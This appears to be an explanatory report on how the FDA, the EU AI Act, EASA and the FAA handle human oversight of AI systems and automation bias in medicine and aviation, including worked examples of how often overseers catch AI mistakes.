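Some medical software needs no evidence of human performance because the law does not treat it as a device. In 2016 Congress excluded software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. In simplified form, they are:

1. The software does not analyze medical images or signals.
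2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Image-reading AI does not meet the first criterion, so it remains a device. Software that recommends a drug from a patient's records might meet all four, and its maker would then not have to give the FDA a reader study or a usability test. The fourth criterion resembles the full credit the FAA gives pilots. The software is exempt from review because a professional is able to check its recommendation, but nobody has to measure how often professionals actually check.

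The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* on January 6, 2026. Under the 2022 version, software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion. The FDA removed most of that language and now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, along with how automated the software is. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* connects this to automation bias, which the FDA considers more likely when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. For example, a doctor choosing an antibiotic on a ward round may have time to read the software's reasons, but a doctor treating a stroke may not, even if the screen shows the same amount of detail.

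Urgency fits more logically there, because time affects whether a doctor can review a recommendation, not whether the software has made one. The change also makes the outcome less predictable for manufacturers, since the FDA has replaced a nearly automatic rule with a judgment. One passage still treats software for urgent decisions as failing the third criterion, which the National Law Review suggests may be an oversight.

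The FDA also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It had previously associated single recommendations with a greater risk of automation bias. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance does not explain how to decide whether only one option is appropriate. If the software omits a second reasonable option, the doctor may see nothing on the screen that suggests it.

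Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revised guidance on clinical decision support software as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move toward deregulation.

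### Generative AI and later monitoring

Generative AI can answer so many kinds of question that no fixed set of cases covers them all. In August 2026 the FDA used a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask for comments on how to evaluate it. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The agency had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

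The FDA's discussion paper outlines two stages of testing before a product goes on sale, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes them in detail. The first stage uses benchmarks in ten areas, one of which, communication, includes automation bias. The second, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, from tests on past patients' data to a prospective study. Lenz explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that benchmarks may miss problems with how people use a device or how it fits into their work.

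Some of the five forms would not reveal those problems. In a shadow deployment, for instance, the software runs on real cases but clinicians never see its answers. That can show how often the software is wrong, but not how often a clinician would catch the mistake. A prospective study in which clinicians use the software could measure both.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies bring such products to market, favors this because a study before launch tests only one version of the software on one group of patients. Monitoring would reveal changes that no earlier study could, but counting the mistakes that clinicians fail to catch requires someone to establish the right answer independently. In ordinary care, that may happen only after a patient has been harmed.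 *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the FDA cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software.

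## The EU AI Act: a duty of human oversight and whether it can be tested

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many systems whose failure could injure people and some that influence decisions such as hiring. People must be able to oversee these systems "effectively", but the Act does not set a minimum rate for catching mistakes.

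Two kinds of organization share the duty. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If a company sells hospitals software that recommends insulin doses, the company is the provider and each hospital is a deployer.

### What the provider has to build in

Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows.

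The first paragraph requires the provider to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker of the insulin software would therefore have to consider doctors who approve doses without looking at the patient's blood results.

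The third paragraph requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that holds back any unusually large dose until a doctor confirms it. The provider can also specify a measure for the hospital to carry out, such as a second opinion on those doses.

The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

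1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

Awareness of automation bias is much harder to inspect than a stop button, which an inspector can test by pressing it. Awareness is a state of mind, and a doctor who understands the bias well can still approve a wrong dose at the end of a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias and left out others, such as the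 tendency to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms are more accurate than people.

### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border guards are obvious users of such software.

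Article 14 specifies how many people must check a match, but it does not set an error rate for them. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 9%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because they look at the same two photographs and both know that the software has declared a match. Under the formula that nuclear analysts use for high dependence, the second person would miss 65% of the false matches that the first had missed, so about 20% would get past both. Checking separately prevents one person from influencing the other, but it does not make similar faces easier to tell apart.

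### What the deployer has to do

Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

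Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organize its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, and does not specify how many cases one person may oversee. In an eight-hour shift, a doctor has about two and a half minutes per recommendation when reviewing 200 of them, and 36 seconds when reviewing 800.

According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, organizations tend to point to an organizational chart and assume it proves they have met the duty. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether those people are competent or have time to do the work.

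The 2026 amendments also softened a separate duty, covering all AI systems, to make staff literate in AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change does not affect Article 26, which still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence.

### A figure for the system but not for its overseer

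Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not set that level, but the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the technical documentation must also cover accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. No article requires an equivalent figure for the human overseer, so a hospital receives the system's accuracy but not the overseer's, and it needs both to estimate how many mistakes will reach patients.

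The difference exists because a provider can measure its software before selling it, but does not know how well each hospital will train its doctors or how busy they will be. No single catch rate could apply to every hospital. The provider could still report how well doctors performed in a test under stated conditions, as makers of image-reading software already do for the FDA.

### When the duties apply, and in which industries

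Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The new dates depend on how a system comes under the Act.

| Field | How the Act reaches it | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Product laws in Annex I, Section A | Articles 14, 15 and 26 | 2 August 2028 |
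| Aviation | Product laws in Annex I, Section B | The Commission must take Articles 14 and 15 into account in aviation rules | 27 July 2026 |
| Energy supply | List of uses in Annex III | Articles 14, 15 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer that launches a product in 2027 could keep selling it for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

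AI in a medical device is high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if device law requires an independent assessment. The assessor then checks human oversight as part of the ordinary device review. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product laws already protect people equally well, and it may limit Articles 14 and 15 for those products. It cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would keep its duty even if the manufacturer's became narrower.

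Articles 14 and 15 apply to aviation products only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. The 2026 regulation extended this obligation to seven more articles of the aviation law. The phrase "taken into account" leaves room to adapt the requirements, and EASA is working out how to turn them into aviation specifications. Article 26 is not among these requirements, so an airline's duties would have to come from aviation law itself.

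It is less certain whether the oversight duty applies to nuclear power. Annex I contains no nuclear safety law, but Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supply, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The category does not mention reactors, so applying it to a nuclear plant that supplies the grid is an inference. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a narrow gateway because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

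One condition is that the AI must be a safety component, a term the 2026 regulation redefined. It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that advises operators which valve to close in an emergency could qualify. Software that only schedules work more efficiently would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

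A company cannot escape the high-risk category simply by putting a person in charge, according to another law firm, Arthur Cox, citing the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). However, a provider may decide for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only reviews an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system too, and that the criteria for this exception omit automation bias.

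### Is enabling oversight enough?

Read literally, the Act requires the provider to enable oversight but not to guarantee its result. The company selling the insulin software could explain automation bias in the manual, put a reminder on the screen and consider its duty met. It could fairly point out that it has no control over a hospital's night shifts.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, someone has to check whether a measure meant to raise awareness did so. They would accept automation bias in practice as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed.

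Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act divides responsibility badly. Psychologists attribute automation bias partly to interface design, which the provider controls, and partly to workload, training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. But the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's article. They would interpret "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 to include awareness of automation bias, so that a deployer such as a hospital would be responsible for the causes it controls.

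Their case seems stronger against the hospital than against the provider. Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. If a hospital gives its doctors 36 seconds per dose, they may oversee even a well-designed system poorly, and the hospital would be mainly at fault. However, a provider that had never watched anyone use its product would find it hard to show that effective oversight was possible.

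The 2026 regulation gives a little support to each side. Lawmakers included an explicit "no guarantee" clause for AI literacy but not for Article 14, though they did not make Article 14 require a result either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has had no occasion to because the duties do not yet apply. The answer matters because breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

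Even on the stricter reading, a regulator would have trouble proving that automation bias had caused a particular mistake. A doctor who approves one wrong dose may have deferred to the software or may have made the same error without it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records for signs of inattention. Approving 200 recommendations in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, would be a strong sign.

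In some fields, people disagree about which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which gives the overseer numerical evidence of unfairness. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. Testing an overseer is much easier when the output has a right answer, as an insulin dose often does.

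### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment. With a checklist, an auditor would ask whether overseers have been adequately trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, researchers would record whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time noticed wrong outputs and overrode them correctly.

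The case for the checklist is mostly practical. Auditors already work this way, small companies can afford it, and everyone knows in advance what they have to do. But Langer and colleagues warn that an organization could meet every item on the list without overseeing the system effectively. They also see no obvious place to end the list, which could grow to include the overseers' skills and how long they may work without a break.

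An experiment measures whether oversight is effective, which users of the checklist have to assume. But it requires people trained in research methods, and its results may not transfer from one hospital to another. Someone would also have to decide whether to repeat it after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues point out that it often takes several studies to reach a reliable conclusion, for example about which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

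They suggest combining the two, running an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A hospital with trained doctors, a good manual and a working stop button would pass even if its doctors missed half of the software's mistakes. It would be safer to choose systems for experiments by how much harm an uncaught mistake could do. That would also fit Article 14, which ties oversight measures to risk.

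Laux and Ruschemeier think that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. They propose that standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. As a cheaper alternative, psychologists could verify a checklist of known causes and remedies of automation bias. Auditors could then ask better questions, but they still would not know how often a particular hospital's doctors catch mistakes.

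### What evidence the authorities have asked for

The European Commission has not yet answered the question in its guidelines. Its May 2026 draft is not binding and deals with which systems are high-risk. In the draft, the Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Under the amended Act, these must cover Articles 14, 15 and 26, among other subjects.

A European standard could have more legal effect. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. It was still in development in December 2025, and a draft does not give providers that legal protection.

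Because of this presumption, the standard's writers may in effect decide whether providers have to test overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests can capture standard-setting. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho addressed how openly the standards bodies work.

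Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives the most specific advice. Its non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognize the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. Deployers would use the mode before the system goes live and in training, but never with real patients, because a planted error could lead to a real treatment error.

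AESIA also lists 32 documents that could help show compliance. For the forced error mode, it asks for manuals that describe the function, but it does not ask for the overseers' scores or specify a passing score. A provider could therefore supply the suggested manuals without anyone having taken the test.

### Twenty planted errors

A hospital that did run the test might give its doctors 200 dose recommendations, 20 of them deliberately wrong. If the doctors catch 14, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%, so they might be missing anywhere from about one mistake in seven to just over half.

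That range makes any pass mark unreliable. If the hospital required at least 14 catches, doctors who catch 60% of mistakes would pass about a quarter of the time, and doctors who catch 80% would fail about one time in eleven. To narrow the range to five percentage points either side, the hospital would have to plant about 320 errors. With one planted error in every ten recommendations, the doctors would have to review 3,200 recommendations.

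The average can also hide a doctor who is dangerously bad at catching errors. If four doctors each saw five of the errors, they might have caught five, five, four and none, which averages 70%. Retraining or replacing the fourth doctor would help the hospital more than debating whether 70% is enough.

The score also depends on what counts as a catch. If the doctors rejected 14 wrong doses but replaced three of them with other wrong doses, they corrected only 11 of the 20, or 55%. AESIA's example implies the stricter definition, because the doctor has to supply the right dose.

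The hospital should count mistaken rejections as well. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that, because the Act mentions only automation bias, providers may encourage overseers to distrust the system too much. Suppose the doctors also reject 18 of the 180 correct recommendations, or 10%. If the software is wrong in 2% of real cases, then in 1,000 recommendations the doctors will miss 6 of the 20 wrong doses and reject 98 of the 980 correct ones. In the worst case, where every mistaken rejection leads to a wrong dose, patients would receive 104 wrong doses, compared with 20 if nobody had checked. Many of the replacement doses might be harmless, but the 70% catch rate would not show whether they were.

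No legal text sets a minimum detection rate. If doctors catch 14 of 20 mistakes, the provider could argue that they reduce the risk substantially, and the regulator could reply that the doctors have not minimized it. A pass mark could be based on a comparison of the doctors' results with and without the software, or on how much harm patients can be expected to tolerate. For example, if no more than one recommendation in 1,000 may end in an uncaught mistake, and the software is wrong in 2% of cases, doctors have to catch at least 95% of its errors. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, they would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row.

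## EASA's guidance on AI assistance and human-AI teaming

EASA is turning the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, into detailed specifications for aviation. Its guidance is much more detailed than the Act on how people and AI should share work. It does not specify how often a pilot or controller must catch the AI's mistakes, and it does not require manufacturers to estimate that rate.

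### From assistance to automation

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the person keeps. It calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", where people and an AI system share tasks or decisions under human oversight.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Gathers or analyzes information | Improves the cockpit display of nearby aircraft | Works much as before |
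| 1B: assistance | Supports a decision | Proposes the best airport for a diversion | Judges the proposal and decides |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks assigned in advance | Configures the aircraft for landing | Directs the system and can override any action |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and can take on or hand back tasks | Serves as a "virtual co-pilot" for a single pilot | Shares authority, monitors and can step in |
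| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with little oversight | Flies one of a fleet of drones | Supervises the fleet and steps in after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Flies with no pilot on board or on the ground | Nothing |

At Level 1B, a bad proposal does no harm until the pilot accepts it. At Level 2A, the system may already be acting on its mistake, so the pilot has to notice and undo it. If the system wrongly continues a landing, for instance, the pilot can still break off the approach but may have only seconds to do so. At Level 2B, the pilot no longer approves every decision. At Level 3A, the person intervenes only after an alert, so this oversight offers no protection against a mistake that doesn't trigger one.

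One example of what companies are developing is FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) quotes its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That role for the pilot would probably put the system at Level 1B.

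EASA considers the severity of failures separately from the level, because the level does not indicate how dangerous a mistake would be. A system that proposes diversion airports is at a lower level than one that tunes the radio automatically, but its mistakes could be far more serious. An applicant must classify a system by the highest level it can reach, and choose the higher level if in doubt.

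### Guidance, proposals and no final rule

EASA has published concept papers and notices of proposed amendment (NPAs). The concept papers set objectives for AI systems and, where possible, suggest ways to meet them. They are not binding, but EASA may use them in individual certification projects. The NPAs formally propose new aviation requirements.

| Document | Published | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
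| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Non-binding guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 10, 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | June 3, 2026 | Adds Level 3 and more types of AI | Comments closed on August 12, 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general specifications to each field of aviation | Apparently not yet published |

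The first NPA covers human factors, ethics and assurance of the AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. In early December, EASA still described Issue 3 as "proposed" and does not appear to have adopted any of the new specifications.

Issue 2 therefore remains the best guide to what EASA wants from AI that works with people. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new rules, bases the work on Issue 2, though the final requirements could differ. The proposed Issue 3 also covers operations in which the person is far away or absent (EASA, 2026), where a requirement for pilots to catch errors would make little sense.

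### What the system has to do for its user

Issue 2 has 34 objectives on human factors and a separate group on explanations. EASA considers the existing rules on displays and controls sufficient for AI at Level 1A. Explanations become necessary from Level 1B, because the user has to judge the system's advice.

EASA considers an explanation relevant if it lets the user assess whether a decision is appropriate. For example, a system that advises on diversions might show which weather report it used and how it weighed fuel against distance. The applicant must also decide how detailed explanations should be and when the system should give them. A system should notify the crew before it lowers the landing gear, for instance, because the gear affects how the aircraft flies.

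Two parts of this guidance could make wrong recommendations harder to catch. EASA sees no benefit in explanations during time-critical situations, which is sensible for a busy pilot but leaves them with less information for checking the system's recommendation. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. Those users may be the most prone to automation bias, so they may need more encouragement to check.

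Most of the teaming objectives apply to Level 2B. The system must build a picture of the situation from its data, help users improve their own picture, and support a shared one. EASA wants the shared picture to reflect the user's understanding, and the system to revise its own picture at the user's request. It also wants the system to detect poor decisions in urgent situations and warn the user. These aims can conflict if, for example, a pilot mistakes one runway for another, because a system that adopts the pilot's version can no longer warn about the mistake.

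The user and the system may divide the work differently as conditions change, but only one of them can have a given task at a time. During a descent, the AI might control the speed while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and leaves the throttles alone. EASA warns that confusion over who has a task may lead either party to omit it, so the current division must be clear. If a procedure requires a second person to confirm an action, the system must ask the user to confirm it before acting on its own decision.

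Systems that use ordinary speech have to recognize when the user may have misunderstood them. They could look for clues such as repeated requests or unexpected control movements, then rephrase the message or show it on a screen. They must not talk over a pilot who is speaking to air traffic control. If speech recognition gets worse in a noisy cockpit, the user must have another way to communicate with the system, and muting it is not enough. EASA has similar objectives for gestures. For example, a system should ignore those a pilot makes while chatting.

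EASA expects errors from both the user and the AI system. The design should make users' errors less likely, tolerate those that still happen, and give users a chance to detect and correct them. When the AI fails, it should diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help carry it out. EASA also wants a Level 2B system to determine whether it is "functioning but providing inappropriate output". This is difficult when nothing available to the system indicates that its output is wrong, so a person still needs to check it.

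EASA lists over-reliance first among the ways AI could cause new errors. As systems become more reliable, users may depend on them without understanding how they can fail. EASA expects errors of commission, such as carrying out wrong advice, to become more likely with each step from Level 1B to 2B. Users may also forget to look at relevant information because they believe the AI is handling it. However, none of the 34 human factors objectives deals specifically with over-reliance. EASA relies on the general objectives for reducing errors, plus one that requires systems using ordinary speech to tell users about their limitations.

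Training must include what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions it was not designed for. EASA also expects users to learn enough about how the system works to interpret its behavior during a flight, when there may be no time for an explanation. More detailed training requirements may come later, because EASA plans to amend the licensing rules for pilots and controllers.

### Evidence without a pass rate

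For many objectives, EASA suggests what it calls anticipated means of compliance. Some are design features rather than tests.

| Subject | Evidence that EASA suggests |
|---|---|
| Explanations | Analysis of which outputs need explaining, with a justified choice of detail and timing |
| Shared situation awareness | Trials with users that compare their understanding with the system's picture |
| Task allocation | A written description of who does what, and a review of operating procedures |
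| Communication | A demonstration for each scenario in which users could misinterpret the system |
| Users' errors | Analysis of likely errors, tests with a broad range of users, and logs of errors in service |
| Over-reliance | Nothing specific |
| Training | Instructions and procedures for responding to the system's warnings |

EASA does not say how many users should take part in these trials or what share of them should succeed. It also does not ask for a trial in which the AI gives wrong advice. A manufacturer could use trials to show that pilots' assessment of a situation matches the system's, without learning what happens when the system's assessment is wrong.

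EASA considers its existing flight deck design rules a valid starting point for Level 1 systems in the cockpit. These rules include simulator trials of new or complex features. For air traffic control, EASA acknowledges that the main European regulation contains no human factors requirements for the design of controllers' equipment, although safety assessments must cover the people affected by a change. EASA instead refers applicants to existing methods for assessing human performance.

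EASA comes closest to setting a performance standard in its guidance on checks that two people now do together. If an AI system replaces one of them, the applicant should review the procedures to ensure "at least the same level of effectiveness as with two human team ...". EASA does not explain how to measure effectiveness. A system that performs as well as the person it replaces might not be enough to maintain it.

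If two pilots take turns choosing a route, each chooses badly once in 100 times, and each catches 80% of the other's mistakes, then two bad routes in every 1,000 go uncaught. An AI system could replace one of the pilots and be equally good at choosing routes and at catching the other pilot's mistakes. But if the remaining pilot trusts the AI and catches only half of its mistakes, uncaught bad routes rise to 3.5 in every 1,000. Comparing the AI with the pilot it replaced would miss this increase, because it comes from a change in the remaining pilot's behavior.

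### A probability for the advice but not for the pilot

In its objectives on explanations and human factors, EASA neither sets a human error probability nor asks applicants to estimate one. It does ask them to "minimise the likelihood" of users' errors. In summarizing its existing guidance on flight decks, it describes the probabilities of crew error as "impossible to predict".

It treats the AI differently. Although aviation regulators do not usually assign a failure probability to conventional software, EASA expects an estimate of how often a machine learning model will fail whenever the safety assessment has to be quantitative. The suggested method has nine steps, which in simplified form are:

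1. Describe the model's inputs, its outputs and any processing before or after it.
2. List the ways it could fail.
3. Choose measures of its performance and set provisional thresholds.
4. Convert those measures into a probability for each type of failure.
5. Estimate how much worse the model might do on new data, and add a margin.
6. Recalculate the failure probabilities with that margin.
7. Work out how later processing changes them.
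8. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually common, and reduce their effects.
9. Set the safety requirements.

The fifth step depends on the difference between the model's error rate on the data used to develop it, $E_{in}$, and its error rate on new data, $E_{out}$:

$$E_{out} = E_{in} + \text{generalization gap}$$

The true gap is unknown, so the applicant has to find an upper limit for it. EASA acknowledges that linking probability in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

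A hypothetical AI adviser recommends routes around storms. It recommends an unsafe route in 0.2% of the cases used to develop it, and the manufacturer adds 0.1 percentage points in case it does worse on new ones. At 0.3%, crews who consult it once every 30 flight hours will get unsafe advice about once every 10,000 hours. The worst likely result is severe turbulence and some injuries, which the manufacturer classifies as a major failure. The usual limit for major failures is about one per 100,000 flight hours. To meet it, crews would have to reject at least nine out of ten unsafe routes, but EASA does not ask the manufacturer to state that figure or test whether crews achieve it.

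Human performance is mainly an assumption in the assessment. The applicant describes how people will use the system, including when it isn't working properly, and uses that description to judge how severe failures would be. Issue 2 calls for applicants to define and validate their assumptions. If an applicant assumes that crews will notice an unsafe route, a reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence, but EASA does not specify what kind.

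An average error rate could also be misleading. EASA warns that its error estimates are averages and asks applicants to look for conditions in which the model does worse. If the adviser makes most of its mistakes when storms are developing quickly, those mistakes will come when crews are busiest and probably least able to check its advice.

EASA tells applicants to confirm that duplicated components meant to be independent have uncorrelated errors. Its human factors objectives contain no similar check for a person and an AI system. A pilot and an AI adviser that rely on the same faulty weather data could easily make the same mistake.

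EASA reduces its dependence on the human check in other ways. At first, it will not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of assurance, which broadly correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. It will accept models trained on unlabeled data only in components that need a low level of assurance. If the manufacturer cannot fully explain or verify the AI, EASA suggests monitoring its output automatically and switching to a conventional backup when necessary. These precautions limit the damage when a pilot misses a mistake, so it matters less how often pilots miss them.

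### Counting after the system enters service

The manufacturer could measure human performance more easily once the system is in use. EASA requires the system to record enough data to reconstruct its behavior and its interactions with the user. It also requires applicants to set target values and thresholds to check whether their design assumptions still hold. EASA's examples mostly concern the data the AI receives, but an assumption that crews will reject unsafe routes is also a design assumption.

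Crews flying 1,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours each per year would consult the route adviser about 100,000 times and receive about 300 unsafe recommendations. If they rejected 270 of these, their catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. No affordable simulator trial would measure the rate this precisely under real conditions. But somebody would have to compare every recommendation, or a large sample, with the weather that followed, and the airlines would have relied on an unmeasured catch rate for a year.

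### Why EASA does not ask for a number

EASA does not argue at length against measuring human error in AI-assisted operations, but several of its reasons can be inferred from its guidance. EASA says the form an error takes depends on the particular system, the setting and how the user and the AI divide the work, so a probability from one cockpit might mean little in another. It also acknowledges that nobody yet fully understands the complexity of human-AI teams, so a precise figure could give false confidence.

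In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) calls its approach "human-centred" and emphasizes that the person needs a clear and workable role. It warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Answering that question well would improve safety more than an analyst's guess at an error probability.

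These are strong reasons not to set one error rate for all of aviation, but weaker reasons not to measure performance with a particular product. If errors depend on the system and the setting, that is a reason to test each system in its own setting. A manufacturer could plant bad routes among good ones in a simulator and report how often pilots catch the bad ones, for that aircraft alone.

EASA also relies heavily on some human checks without measuring how well they work. It says that AI tools used by approved organizations, such as manufacturers and airlines, may not need formal qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies their output. For example, a maintenance company might use AI to find cracks in X-ray images. An inspector who examined every image without seeing the AI's answer would provide an independent check. If the inspector looked only at the cracks the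 AI had marked, the check would not be independent and the company would have to qualify the tool. The distinction is sensible, but even an independent inspector misses some cracks.

It is not yet clear whether anyone who commented on the NPA asked for a measure of human performance. EASA's responses should show what objections it received and whether it changed the proposal.

### The FAA: a tool, not a teammate

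The FAA views AI differently. The first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists "Avoid Personification" among its seven principles and tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer. The FAA writes that "AI cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions."

EASA uses "virtual co-pilot" as an example of Level 2B and expects AI systems to "soon become teammates". It proposes "human-AI resource management", modeled on the training that teaches crews to work together. The FAA says AI cannot be part of that kind of teamwork, although AI can affect the crew's responsibilities. EASA shares some of the FAA's concerns. To avoid personifying AI, it uses "situation representation" for the information an AI system has about a situation, but it still writes of "shared situation awareness" because that is easier to read.

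One of the FAA's two reasons for its principle is that describing AI as a colleague obscures a shift in responsibility. The FAA says that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility for that task shifts from the operator to the system's designer. EASA says that the user remains accountable for the operation throughout Levels 1 and 2. These positions are compatible if the pilot answers for the flight and the designer answers for whether the equipment meets its requirements. They are harder to reconcile at Level 2B, where the system makes some decisions that the pilot does not approve in advance.

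The FAA's other reason is that AI fails differently from people. A confused human co-pilot may hesitate or sound unsure, but an AI system may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and a pilot who expects it to behave like a person may miss the problem. EASA's guidance supports this concern, warning that human-like speech can make users overconfident in a system's abilities.

The FAA wants to handle most problems between people and AI under its existing rules on human factors and automation, unless AI creates a risk that other automation does not. This approach would give manufacturers fewer new requirements and let the FAA draw on decades of experience with autopilots. But the existing rules may not cover a system that argues for its recommendation or renegotiates tasks during a flight. EASA's objectives address both directly. The FAA's principles do not include a human error probability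 either. Even if a manufacturer follows them and calls its product a tool, pilots who talk to it every day might come to treat it as a colleague.

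## Whether human error can be estimated well enough to regulate by

The NRC expects a risk assessment that supports a nuclear plant's application to include human error probabilities. The FAA considers estimates of crew error infeasible for now, and the FDA calls the probability of a use error very difficult to determine. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because two NRC specialists, Xing and Chang, acknowledge in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (2018) that results vary with the method and the analyst, and that a lack of strong data calls the methods' validity into question.

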